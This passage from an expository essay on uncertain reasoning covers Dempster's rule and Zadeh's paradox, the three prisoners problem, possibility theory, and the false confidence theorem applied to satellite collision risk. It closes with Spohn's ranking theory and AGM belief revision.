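| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | Conflict, 0.9801 | Conflict, 0.0099 |
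| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | Conflict, 0.0099 | Tumour, 0.0001 |

The conflict is 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is all on the tumour, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. Under the rule, then, the patient certainly has the condition that both doctors thought very unlikely. As *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out, the size of the two small numbers makes no difference. If each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million, the result would still be 1.

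*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) faults Dempster's rule for turning a trivial agreement into complete certainty. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* also faults the rule. Defenders often advise users to check how much the sources conflict before trusting a result, but that paper argues that there is no theory for determining beforehand when the result is trustworthy.

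Others blame the inputs. The first doctor put no mass on any set containing concussion, which makes its plausibility 0, and the second did the same to meningitis. If both doctors are right about what they exclude, only the tumour is left. Bayesian updating gives the same result. If the three conditions start out equally probable, and the first doctor's findings favour meningitis, concussion and tumour in the ratio 99 : 0 : 1 and the second's in the ratio 0 : 99 : 1, conditioning also makes the tumour certain. So the example can hardly show that Dempster's rule is worse than Bayesian updating. The problem is that doctors make mistakes, which these mass functions don't allow for.

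Shafer's usual remedy is discounting. If a source is reliable to degree r, the agent multiplies all its masses by r and puts the remaining 1 − r on the full list of answers. Applied to both doctors before combination, this gives:

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

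Discounting each doctor's testimony by 1% is enough to remove the paradox. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* denies that discounting beforehand can solve every such problem, and *DSmT* makes a similar complaint about Rolf Haenni, who defended the rule by changing the example. These objections have some merit, because the reliability figures need a basis, and an agent that discounts only after it sees a conflict is adjusting its inputs to get an acceptable answer. In this case, though, almost any reliability figure below 100% leads to the same sensible conclusion.

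Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory called the transferable belief model, offered a third diagnosis. He allowed the agent to skip step 4, which leaves 0.0001 on the tumour and the conflict, 0.9999, on the empty set. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (1992) links this to an "open world", in which the true answer may be missing from the list.

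Shafer replied that the user can get the same effect by adding an answer that none of the evidence counts against. If the list includes "something else", and everything the doctors found is compatible with it, that answer receives the 0.9999. Either way, the agent keeps a record of the disagreement, which seems much better than losing it. But the agent can't tell from the number whether a doctor was wrong, the list was incomplete or the evidence wasn't independent.

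Other rules treat the conflict as ignorance. Ronald Yager's rule assigns it to the full list of answers. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that produced it, on the assumption that one of the sources is right.

| Rule | Result for the two doctors |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Tumour 1 |
| Smets, without rescaling | Empty set 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
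| Yager | Any of the three 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |

Dubois and Prade's answer is probably closest to what a sensible person would conclude. With either of the last two rules, however, an agent that receives its evidence piece by piece can reach different conclusions depending on the order. Suppose one source is certain of meningitis, another of concussion and a third of meningitis. If the agent combines the first two, the question stays open, and the third source then settles it as meningitis. If it combines the two meningitis sources first and adds the concussion source last, the question is left open.

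### A lower bound, or a belief in its own right

Belief and plausibility can be treated mathematically as lower and upper probabilities. For every belief function, there is a set of probability distributions whose smallest value for each event is the event's belief and whose largest is its plausibility, a fact that Fagin and Halpern (1990) use in *A new approach to updating beliefs*. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "blue or yellow" reproduces the lower and upper probabilities exactly.

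The reverse does not hold, because many credal sets have lower probabilities that no mass function can produce. Even when a mass function can produce them, it may lose information about the credal set, as lower probabilities do in general. In Fagin and Halpern's example, the belief function keeps the ranges of two probabilities but loses the fact that they are always equal. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl finds that conditional statements cause particular difficulty, and that the usual ways of encoding if-then rules as belief functions give odd results when the rules are chained.

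Smets and Shafer reject this reading. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (Smets, 1990) treats a degree of belief as a single number that measures support, with no unknown probability behind it. When the agent learns that some answers are impossible, the mass on each set moves to the subset that remains possible, which is why the model is called "transferable". For betting, Smets uses a separate step, the pignistic transformation, to convert the masses into ordinary probabilities. Shafer likewise denies that Betty's 0.9 is a lower bound on the probability that a tree fell, because he thinks no such probability exists.

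This may sound like a quarrel about words, but the two readings lead to different updates.

### The three prisoners

A governor has pardoned one of three prisoners, a, b and c, at random, and the other two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. How strongly should prisoner a now believe that he was pardoned?

The jailer has a choice only if a has the pardon. The masses before the answer are therefore:

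- 1/3 on "a has the pardon", which covers two cases, one where the jailer names b and one where he names c;
- 1/3 on "b has the pardon and the jailer names c";
- 1/3 on "c has the pardon and the jailer names b".

Take the lower-bound reading first. Let α be the probability that the jailer names b when he has a choice. By ordinary conditioning, a's probability of having the pardon is

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1 + α).

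If the jailer would toss a coin, α is 1/2 and the result is 1/3, so prisoner a has learned nothing about his own chances. But prisoner a doesn't know α. As α goes from 0 to 1, the result goes from 0 to 1/2, so the generalised Bayes rule gives the interval [0, 1/2].

Dempster conditioning combines the original masses with a mass of 1 on "the jailer names b". This moves all of the first 1/3 to "a has the pardon and the jailer names b". It discards the second 1/3, which conflicts with the jailer's answer, and leaves the third unchanged. Rescaling then gives a and c 1/2 each.

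The difference arises because the first transfer moves the whole third, as though the jailer were sure to name b whenever he could (α = 1). Fagin and Halpern call the process "somewhat unnatural". If the jailer had named c, the same steps would again have given 1/2, but as though α were 0, and no jailer can have both habits. Gong and Meng trace the puzzle to assumptions of this kind, which are plausible individually but cannot hold together. Prisoner a can thus foresee that his belief will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears, which is absurd. The generalised Bayes rule avoids this, but it dilates his belief from exactly 1/3 to the interval [0, 1/2], whichever name he hears.

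Shafer replies that Dempster's rule doesn't apply to this case. The jailer will never name prisoner a, which biases his answer, and the rule's independence requirement excludes such bias. The same bias misleads a Bayesian who conditions on "b will die" without considering how the jailer chose his answer. This defence works, but it requires the user to recognise the bias before applying the rule.

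Smets instead defends Dempster conditioning with a story about an army camp. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard one of three posts. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or 2, the second may go to any of them, and the third always goes to post 1. An attacker sees that post 2 is empty. Dempster conditioning gives a belief of 2/3 that the guard is at post 1, because the first or third soldier, if picked, would have to be there.

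The generalised Bayes rule gives post 1 a lower probability of only 1/2, because it allows for the case where the first soldier would have chosen post 2 and the second post 3. In that case, the empty post means that the officer didn't pick the first soldier, and the other two remain equally likely. Smets answers that the attacker has no probabilities for the soldiers' choices, so seeing an empty post gives no reason to revise the 1/3 for each soldier.

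That is consistent but risky. If the officer repeats the draw every night and the soldiers do have those habits, the guard will be at post 1 on only half the nights when post 2 is empty, and a belief of 2/3 will overstate the evidence. When the masses come from a repeatable process, the generalised Bayes rule seems safer. Dempster's rule is easier to justify for one-off testimony such as Betty's. Smets himself complained that authors too often treat belief functions as bounds on a probability and then carelessly apply Dempster's conditioning to them.

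### What combination costs

A list of n answers has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each may carry mass. Ten answers give 1,023 subsets, so combining two mass functions can take about a million multiplications. Thirty answers give more than a billion subsets. Most evidence puts mass on only a few subsets, but each new source can multiply the number that carry mass. Exact combination of many sources is #P-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

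Designers can limit the sets in advance. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains neural networks that output belief functions. Some of the experiments with ten classes allow only 20 of the 1,013 sets with two or more members. Shafer and Prakash Shenoy showed that a program can also work on small parts of the problem and pass the results between them if the evidence has a suitable tree structure.

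A program can also use random sampling. It repeatedly draws one set from each source and takes their intersection, discarding the draw if the intersection is empty. Only a fraction 1 − K of the draws is usable, which is one in ten thousand for Zadeh's doctors. Shafer found that conflict tends to grow as evidence accumulates, so the method is slowest on large problems, where an approximation is most needed.

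## Possibility theory: how far the evidence leaves each answer open

A possibility distribution rates how far the evidence leaves each answer open, and these ratings determine the rating of every proposition that covers several answers. Thirty answers therefore need only thirty numbers, whereas a mass function over them may need more than a billion. This simplicity limits what the theory can express, but it also allows a statistical guarantee that ordinary probability distributions over a continuous quantity cannot provide.

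### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution π gives each state a number from 0 to 1. A 0 means the state is ruled out, and a 1 means it would be no surprise at all, though it need not be likely. At least one state must have possibility 1, and any number of others may too.

The possibility of a proposition is that of its most possible state, and its necessity is one minus the possibility of its negation:

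Π(A) = the maximum of π(s) over the states s in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Suppose an examination leaves meningitis open to degree 1, concussion to degree 0.6 and a tumour to degree 0.3.

| Proposition | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 1 | 0.4 |
| Concussion | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tumour | 0.3 | 0 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 1 | 0.7 |
| Concussion or tumour | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that knows nothing gives every state possibility 1. Both A and not-A then have possibility 1 and necessity 0, which means the agent has no evidence for or against either. No single probability distribution can express this lack of evidence.

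### Surprise and fuzzy truth

The economist G. L. S. Shackle, whom Dubois calls a pioneer of possibility theory, had worked out most of it by the middle of the twentieth century. Shackle measured how surprised a person would be if an event happened, and treated the event as only as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen. His degree of surprise corresponds to one minus the event's possibility.

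Zadeh developed the theory in 1978 from fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. A man of 65 might belong to the set of old people to degree 0.7. If an agent hears only that the president is old, Zadeh takes 0.7 as the possibility that the president is 65.

This origin leads people to confuse possibility with fuzzy truth. If everyone knows that the president is 65, "the president is old" may be true to degree 0.7, though nobody is uncertain about the president's age. Possibility applies when the age is unknown, and "the president is 65" is then simply true or false. The calculations also differ. The usual fuzzy logic gives "A and B" the smaller of the two degrees of truth, whereas the possibility of "A and B" can be lower than that of either part. For example, an agent that knows nothing about A gives possibility 1 to A and possibility 1 to not-A, but possibility 0 to "A and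 not-A".

### Conditioning by product and by minimum

When the agent learns E, it gives every state outside E possibility 0. If no remaining state then has possibility 1, the agent must raise at least one to 1. The numerical version of the theory does this through conditioning by product, which divides every remaining value by Π(E), so that π(s) = π(s | E) × Π(E). The ordinal version replaces the product with a minimum, which raises the most possible remaining states to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

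Suppose a test rules out meningitis:

| | Before | After, by product | After, by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Tumour | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The product rule preserves ratios, so a tumour is still half as possible as concussion. The minimum rule uses only the order of the values, so labels such as "normal", "odd" and "very odd" would work as well as numbers. This rule suits an agent that finds 1953 a more plausible birth year for the president than 1952, and 1952 more plausible than 1951, but can't say by how much. Dubois asks anyone who uses the numerical version to explain where the numbers come from.

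The ordinal version combines findings by taking the minimum, so weak pieces of evidence cannot add up to strong evidence. If two independent findings each limit the possibility of a tumour to 0.3, the minimum rule leaves it at 0.3, while the product rule lowers it to 0.09. But the minimum rule avoids double counting when the second finding merely repeats the first, as when Sally repeats what Betty told her.

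Under both rules the agent can give up a belief that turns out to be wrong, as it gave up meningitis here. But a state with possibility 0 stays at 0, so neither rule helps an agent that has completely ruled out the truth. (Ranking theory, which avoids this by never setting a maximum degree of disbelief, is close to the numerical version on a logarithmic scale.)

### Nested evidence

Possibility values can come from the kind of evidence that belief functions describe. Suppose the evidence puts a mass of 0.4 on meningitis, 0.3 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.3 on all three conditions. Each set lies inside the next, so the pieces of evidence differ in precision but never conflict. The plausibilities of the three conditions are 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the same as the possibilities above. Every possibility measure on a finite list is the plausibility function of nested evidence like this, and its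 necessity measure is the corresponding belief function. Dempster conditioning then gives the same result as the product rule.

A possibility measure Π is also an upper probability. Its credal set contains every distribution P for which P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A. For example, if an expert is at least 60% sure that the president was born between 1952 and 1954, and at least 90% sure of 1950 to 1956, then the years 1952 to 1954 have possibility 1, the other years from 1950 to 1956 have possibility 0.4, and all remaining years have possibility 0.1.

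Only a narrow family of credal sets has this form. Either A or not-A always has possibility 1, so no event can have both a lower probability above 0 and an upper probability below 1. Possibility theory therefore can't represent Ellsberg's urn, where red has a probability of exactly 1/3. The tested coin is a worse problem. Its evidence is balanced, so if the theory is applied directly to the next toss, heads and tails must both have possibility 1, just as they do for the unseen coin. Used this way, the theory can't distinguish balanced evidence from ignorance.

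Possibility theory does better with the coin's bias. Dubois observes that without a prior, the likelihood of a hypothesis (the probability it gives to the data) behaves like a degree of possibility. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, a bias of 0.8 fits best and gets possibility 1. A bias of 0.5 makes the same tosses about 0.15 times as probable, so it gets 0.15. Every bias has possibility 1 for the unseen coin, while only biases very close to 0.5 have a high possibility for the tested coin. The agent has therefore learned from a vacuous start, which the generalised Bayes rule doesn't allow.

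### Noisy tracking and safe-looking satellites

The best statistical case for possibility measures began with work on satellite collisions. When two satellites will pass near each other, operators track them, estimate their positions at closest approach, and calculate the probability of a collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examined an oddity in these calculations called probability dilution.

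Suppose the satellites collide if their centres come within 5 metres. The usual calculation spreads probability around the estimated miss in a bell curve. If the uncertainty is equal in both relevant directions, it gives these collision probabilities:

| Tracking uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Estimated miss of 50 metres | Estimated direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.0000009 | 0.12 |
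| 50 metres | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 200 metres | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 metres | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

In the middle column, the collision probability first rises as the tracking gets worse, as it should, but then falls. Uncertainties of hundreds of metres are normal. At 50 metres, ten times the combined size of the satellites, the operator will already be at least 99.5% confident of safety whatever the data are, even if the satellites are about to collide.

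The arithmetic is correct. A collision requires the true miss to fall within a small fixed disc, and as the bell curve spreads out, less of it covers the disc. More variation would make a collision less likely if the satellites moved at random, say because of a faulty thruster, but worse tracking data has no effect on where the satellites go.

A lower alarm threshold only partly helps. Balch and colleagues tested one that NASA used, a collision probability of 0.00044. With 50 metres of uncertainty, it would catch 91.2% of head-on collisions. At 100 metres it would catch 64.8%, and above about 170 metres it would catch none.

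### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution over a continuous unknown quantity, provided that the distribution has a density with a finite peak. That includes most Bayesian posteriors (the distributions that result from conditioning a prior on data). Let θ be the true value and Q the distribution that the method produces. For any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a proposition A that is false at θ and satisfies

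P( Q(A) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ p,

where P is the probability of the data when θ is true. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.99, some false proposition gets a probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of the data sets that might arise.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The height of the density's peak depends on the data, but some height η is large enough that the peak stays below it with probability at least p.
2. Draw a region B around θ, with size α/η.
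3. Whenever the peak is below η, the probability of B is at most its size times η, which is α.
4. Probabilities sum to 1, so the proposition "the value lies outside B" gets at least 1 − α. It is false, because θ is inside B.

If a ruler's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, then with a flat prior the posterior density never exceeds 0.4 per centimetre. An interval one eighth of a centimetre wide around the true length therefore gets a probability of at most 0.05, and the false claim that the length lies outside it gets at least 0.95, whatever the ruler reads. With more data, the same problem arises for a smaller interval.

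The fourth step depends on additivity, the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1. An agent with poor tracking data has little reason to believe that a collision will happen, but additivity then forces it to believe strongly that none will. Dropping additivity is necessary to avoid the theorem but isn't enough, since a belief function that is only slightly non-additive would do almost as badly.

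### Possibilistic inferential models

The statistician Ryan Martin, one of the theorem's authors, has developed a method that avoids false confidence. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, describes the current version. It starts from the relative likelihood, the likelihood of a value θ divided by the highest likelihood of any value. It then asks how unusual so poor a fit would be:

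π(θ) = the probability, if θ were true, of data whose relative likelihood at θ is no higher than that of the actual data.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 8 of 10 tosses. If its bias were 0.5, outcomes at least this lopsided (0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 heads) would have a total probability of 112/1,024, so a bias of 0.5 gets possibility 0.11. This is the p-value of a significance test. Martin goes further by treating such values as a possibility distribution, which gives every proposition about the coin's bias a possibility and a necessity. "The coin favours heads" gets a necessity of 0.89, whereas a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives it a probability of 0.97.

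The guarantee, which Martin calls validity, is that a false proposition gets a necessity above 1 − α in at most a fraction α of data sets. If H is false, the true value θ lies outside H, so N(H) is at most 1 − π(θ). N(H) can therefore exceed 1 − α only if π(θ) is below α, which by construction happens in at most a fraction α of data sets. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses H after seeing the data.

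*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation of the difference. A broad false hypothesis can accumulate posterior probability from the many false possibilities inside it. Its necessity, however, depends only on the best explanation outside it. The truth lies outside it and usually explains the data fairly well, so the false hypothesis usually doesn't get high necessity.

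For the satellites, the method assigns a possibility of exp(−d²/2S²) to a true miss at distance d from the estimated miss, where S is the tracking uncertainty. With an estimated miss of 50 metres, the possibility of a collision is 0.00004 at an uncertainty of 10 metres, 0.67 at 50 metres, 0.975 at 200 metres and 0.999 at 1,000 metres. Worse tracking therefore raises the possibility of a collision and lowers the support for safety.

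However, such answers often settle very little. At 200 metres, "collision" has possibility 0.975 and necessity 0, and "no collision" has possibility 1 and necessity 0.025. These numbers don't reflect the fact that most close approaches end harmlessly. A method that always returned the vacuous answer would also be valid, so we also need to measure how much the agent learns. Martin reports that in large samples, under the usual conditions, the method becomes as informative as the best classical ones.

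The standard version also ignores prior information, though Martin accepts that people rarely know nothing, and there are extensions that include it. Computation can be slow because the basic method simulates many data sets for every value on a fine grid. The guarantee also requires the data to come from one of the distributions in the statistical model. This is the most important condition for safety, and it is a form of realizability, which Bayesian guarantees need too.

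### A rival remedy

A confidence distribution can also fix the satellite calculation. It looks like a posterior, but its intervals contain the truth as often as they should. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) propose this fix in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*. They simulated satellites that would barely collide, with a true miss distance of 1.99 and a collision threshold of 2. As noise increased, the Bayesian method gave more and more confidence in safety. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in safety in only about 5% of data sets.

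In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) answer that the theorem applies to these distributions too. If the true miss distance is 2, the false proposition that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5 tends to get high confidence. Converting the same confidence distribution into a possibility distribution removes the problem. But they concede that satellite operators care only about one-sided questions, such as whether the miss distance is below 2, and a confidence distribution built for the miss distance handles those reliably. The satellite example therefore supports calibrated methods in general more than it supports possibility theory.

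### Propositions nobody asks about

Many Bayesians find the theorem unsurprising. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle, and nobody would have asked about that particular circle. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) accepts that the existence of such propositions alone may not be a serious problem, but warns that an analyst who doesn't know which propositions they are is at risk.

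A false proposition can get a high posterior probability even when it excludes more than a tiny region around the truth. In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) estimated the ratio of two averages, 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio was 10. With 100 noisy observations of each, the posterior gave a probability of 95% or more to the false proposition that the ratio lay outside the interval from 6 to 14 in over 80% of data sets. In a regression example of Martin's, the false proposition is that a line crosses zero to the right of −1, when it really crosses at −3.

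*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) identifies one class of afflicted hypotheses, roughly those that say the truth lies outside some convex region, such as a disc. "No collision" is one of these. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) also says the problem is not confined to trivial or very large sets. The reply from irrelevance is therefore right about the proof but doesn't cover every case that matters.

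A better Bayesian reply is that the theorem describes how a method performs given one particular truth, such as an impending collision, whereas an operator doesn't know the truth and faces many encounters, nearly all harmless. If the prior matches how often each miss distance occurs, and the error model is right, about 3 in 10,000 of the encounters given a probability of 0.0003 will end in collision. The probability is accurate across those encounters, though it looks far too low in the few that end in collision.

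This defence needs a good prior, and the standard calculation doesn't have one. Morris, Hejduk and Newman show in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the calculation tacitly treats all miss vectors as equally likely a priori. For the Hubble telescope, the separate collision probabilities from 2021 to 2024 combine to about 1.2%. Morris and colleagues argue that this figure may be defensible as a Bayesian degree of belief but is doubtful as a forecast of how often such a telescope would be hit.

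### Losses instead of bare confidence

A Bayesian agent can be 99.97% confident that there will be no collision and still have reason to manoeuvre. If a collision would be 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre would remove the risk, the agent should manoeuvre whenever the collision probability exceeds 0.0001. It should therefore do so when the uncertainty is 200 metres. At 1,000 metres the probability is below the threshold, so the agent doesn't manoeuvre. This is less reckless than it sounds, because a small blind manoeuvre would be about as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one, and better tracking would therefore be more useful than spending fuel.

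NASA practitioners reach a similar conclusion from experience. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman point out that manoeuvres interrupt missions and can go wrong, for example when a thruster sticks. They would require positive evidence of danger before moving a satellite, and would treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to move it.

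Balch and colleagues instead recommend drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position and acting whenever the two regions come close enough for a collision. With regions four standard deviations in radius, this would miss at most 0.227% of impending collisions. But if each position has a standard deviation of 200 metres, the operator would have to act on any estimated miss below about 1.6 kilometres, even though the satellites collide only if they pass within 5 metres of each other. Balch and colleagues note that acting can mean collecting more data first, as a Bayesian would also do. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposed replacements offer only theory and leave such practical questions open.

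Losses can thus correct the decision, but they don't change what the probability means to someone who sees it alone. Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low probability produced by poor data doesn't assure that the satellite is safe. An operator who receives only "99.97% safe" can't tell whether it came from good or bad tracking.

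## Ranking theory: firm beliefs that can be revised

An operator who reads "99.97% safe" must still decide whether to treat the satellite as safe and move on to other work. People hold most of their beliefs without a number attached, taking something to be true and reasoning from it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking theory in the 1980s to represent such beliefs. The theory uses degrees of disbelief to determine which beliefs an agent gives up when new evidence contradicts them.

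### Plain belief and the lottery

In *Ranking Theory*, Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn argue that plain belief matters because, unlike a degree of belief, it can be true or false. They want an agent's beliefs to be consistent and closed under logic, meaning the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs taken together. No real agent works out every consequence, so closure describes what the agent is committed to believing.

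Defining plain belief as probability above some threshold, say 0.99, can give a Bayesian agent contradictory beliefs. Henry Kyburg showed this with the lottery paradox, published in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, so the agent believes it, and it believes the same of every other ticket. By closure, it must then also believe that all the tickets will lose, though it knows that one will win.

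A higher threshold below 1 fails in the same way with a bigger lottery. A threshold of 1 avoids the paradox, but the agent then believes only what it is certain of, and conditioning can never make it give up a belief.

Some philosophers blame closure instead of the threshold. They can point to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but expects the book to contain a mistake. Ranking theorists keep closure, and most of the theory's strengths and weaknesses come from that choice.

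### Revising once, and then again

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published an influential theory of plain belief in 1985, now called AGM after their initials. It gives the agent a set of beliefs closed under logic and an entrenchment ordering, which records how reluctant the agent is to give up each belief. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations:

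- Expansion adds a belief and its consequences, even if the result is inconsistent.
- Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it.

To revise by A, the agent contracts by not-A and then adds A. The AGM postulates require the resulting beliefs to include A and to be consistent if A is. If A is consistent with what the agent already believes, the agent keeps all its beliefs. Otherwise, it gives up the least entrenched beliefs first.

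A shortened example from Huber's *Ranking Theory* shows that AGM doesn't determine how to revise beliefs a second time. Sophia expects sun on Wednesday and thinks weather forecasts are always right. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for Wednesday. She trusts forecasts more than her own hunch, so she now expects rain. Wednesday turns out sunny. Either the forecast was wrong or she misheard it, and AGM doesn't settle which she should believe. She began with a set of beliefs and an entrenchment ordering, but the first revision gave her only a new set of beliefs, without the new ordering she needs for the second revision.

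In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates, which carry the ordering through a revision. They are easiest to give in terms of worlds (another word for states), which the agent orders by plausibility:

- Worlds that fit the new information keep their order among themselves.
- So do the worlds that conflict with it.
- If a world that fits was more plausible than a world that conflicts, it stays more plausible.
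- If it was at least as plausible, it stays at least as plausible.

These requirements are sensible, but they don't determine how far the conflicting worlds fall. One permitted method puts every world with a rain forecast ahead of every world without one, and Sophia then concludes on Wednesday that the forecast was wrong. Another promotes only the most plausible world with a rain forecast, and she then concludes that she misheard.

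### Ranking functions

Spohn's solution was to give the gaps between worlds a size. A ranking function κ assigns each world a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity, and at least one world must get 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true, and a contradiction, which is true in no world, gets infinity. It follows that

κ(A or B) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).

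Ranks measure disbelief. The agent believes A when not-A has a rank above 0, and it suspends judgement when A and not-A both have rank 0. A and not-A can't both have a rank above 0, because some world has rank 0 and either A or not-A is true in that world.

The minimum rule also guarantees closure. If the agent believes A and believes B, then not-A and not-B each have a rank above 0. "Not-A or not-B" takes the smaller of the two ranks, which is also above 0, so the agent believes "A and B". The same proof works with a stricter standard for belief, such as requiring the negation to have a rank above 3.

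In the lottery, the agent believes that some ticket will win, so "ticket 1 wins, or ticket 2 wins, and so on" has rank 0. By the minimum rule, at least one of these outcomes has rank 0, and since the lottery is fair, they all do. The agent therefore suspends judgement about whether each ticket will lose, even if there are a million tickets. These beliefs are consistent, but many people would say they believe their own ticket will lose.

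For revision, the agent also needs conditional ranks:

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

If A has rank 2 and "A and B" has rank 5, the agent disbelieves B to degree 3 given A.

### Two revisions in a row

Spohn conditionalisation takes a proposition E and a number n for how firmly the agent believes E after the evidence. It changes the rank of each world w as follows:

- If E is true in w, the new rank is κ(w) − κ(E).
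- If E is false in w, the new rank is κ(w) − κ(not E) + n.

This gives E rank 0 and not-E rank n. Rank differences among the E-worlds and among the not-E-worlds stay the same, and only the distance between the two groups changes. Jeffrey conditioning is the analogous rule for probabilities.

Suppose Sophia hears the forecast clearly, with firmness 5, and later sees the sunshine for herself, with firmness 6:

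| World | At first | After hearing the forecast | After seeing the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun forecast, sunny day | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Sun forecast, rainy day | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Rain forecast, sunny day | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Rain forecast, rainy day | 1 | 0 | 6 |

"Rain forecast" starts with rank 1, so when she hears the forecast, the two worlds with a rain forecast drop by 1 and the two with a sun forecast rise by 5. She now expects rain. "Sunny day" then has rank 2, so when she sees the sun, the two sunny worlds drop by 2 and the two rainy ones rise by 6. She concludes that the forecast was wrong. She still believes she heard it correctly, but with firmness 3 instead of 5.

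If she had heard the forecast over a bad phone line, with firmness 1, the four ranks afterwards would have been 1, 5, 2 and 0. She would have had the same plain beliefs at that stage. But on seeing the sun, she would have given rank 0 to "sun forecast, sunny day" and concluded that she had misheard. The ranks thus contain the information that AGM loses.

A Bayesian using Jeffrey's rule could reach similar verdicts. Ranks have a clearer advantage when the agent has firmly ruled something out. Any finite rank can return to 0, and Huber notes that an agent can give every consistent proposition a finite rank, however many there are. Probability distributions can't always avoid zeros. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi extended probability theory to allow conditioning on events of probability zero, but the result is an ordinary probability distribution, so the agent can't then update on a second event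 that has probability zero under that distribution.

The agent has this advantage only if it accepts evidence with finite firmness. If it accepts E with infinite firmness, not-E gets an infinite rank that later evidence cannot lower. Finite firmness also lets the agent reverse an update if someone later withdraws the evidence.

### Giving up a belief without adopting its opposite

Contraction is Spohn conditionalisation with a firmness of 0. Suppose that on Tuesday a meteorologist tells Sophia that nobody can yet forecast Wednesday's weather, and she gives up her belief that it will rain. The two sunny worlds have ranks 5 and 2, so she lowers each by 2. Both worlds with a rain forecast now have rank 0. She still believes that the forecast was for rain, but she has no belief about whether it will rain on Wednesday.

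But suspended judgement, like a probability of 0.5, doesn't distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. Heads and tails both have rank 0 for the tested coin and for the unseen coin.

AGM contraction also has a disputed feature called recovery, which means that if an agent gives up a belief and then adds it back, all its old beliefs return. In Sven Ove Hansson's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any children. A reliable source then mentions that she had a child. Recovery restores the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, though the only evidence for either was the novel. Contraction by ranks has the same result.

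### Ranks, possibilities and tiny probabilities

The formula π(w) = 2^(−κ(w)) turns any ranking function into a possibility distribution. The minimum rule for ranks becomes the maximum rule for possibilities, and subtracting ranks becomes dividing possibilities, as in product-based conditioning. Any other base above 1 also works.

Ranks also resemble orders of magnitude of probability. Choose a very small number ε and read rank k as a probability of roughly ε to the power k:

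| Rank | Possibility | Rough probability if ε is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Not small |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| Infinity | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks. Adding a few probabilities gives a total of about the same size as the largest, which corresponds to taking the lowest rank. This correspondence fails when there are many alternatives, since a thousand events with a probability of 0.001 each can add up to certainty. Kern-Isberner and colleagues therefore reject the idea that ranks are really probabilities. If belief meant a probability close to 1, the lottery paradox would return.

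### Huber's consistency argument

Huber (2006), in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, defends the rules for ranks with a counterpart to the Dutch book argument. Inconsistent or incomplete beliefs take the place of sure losses. The argument has three premises:

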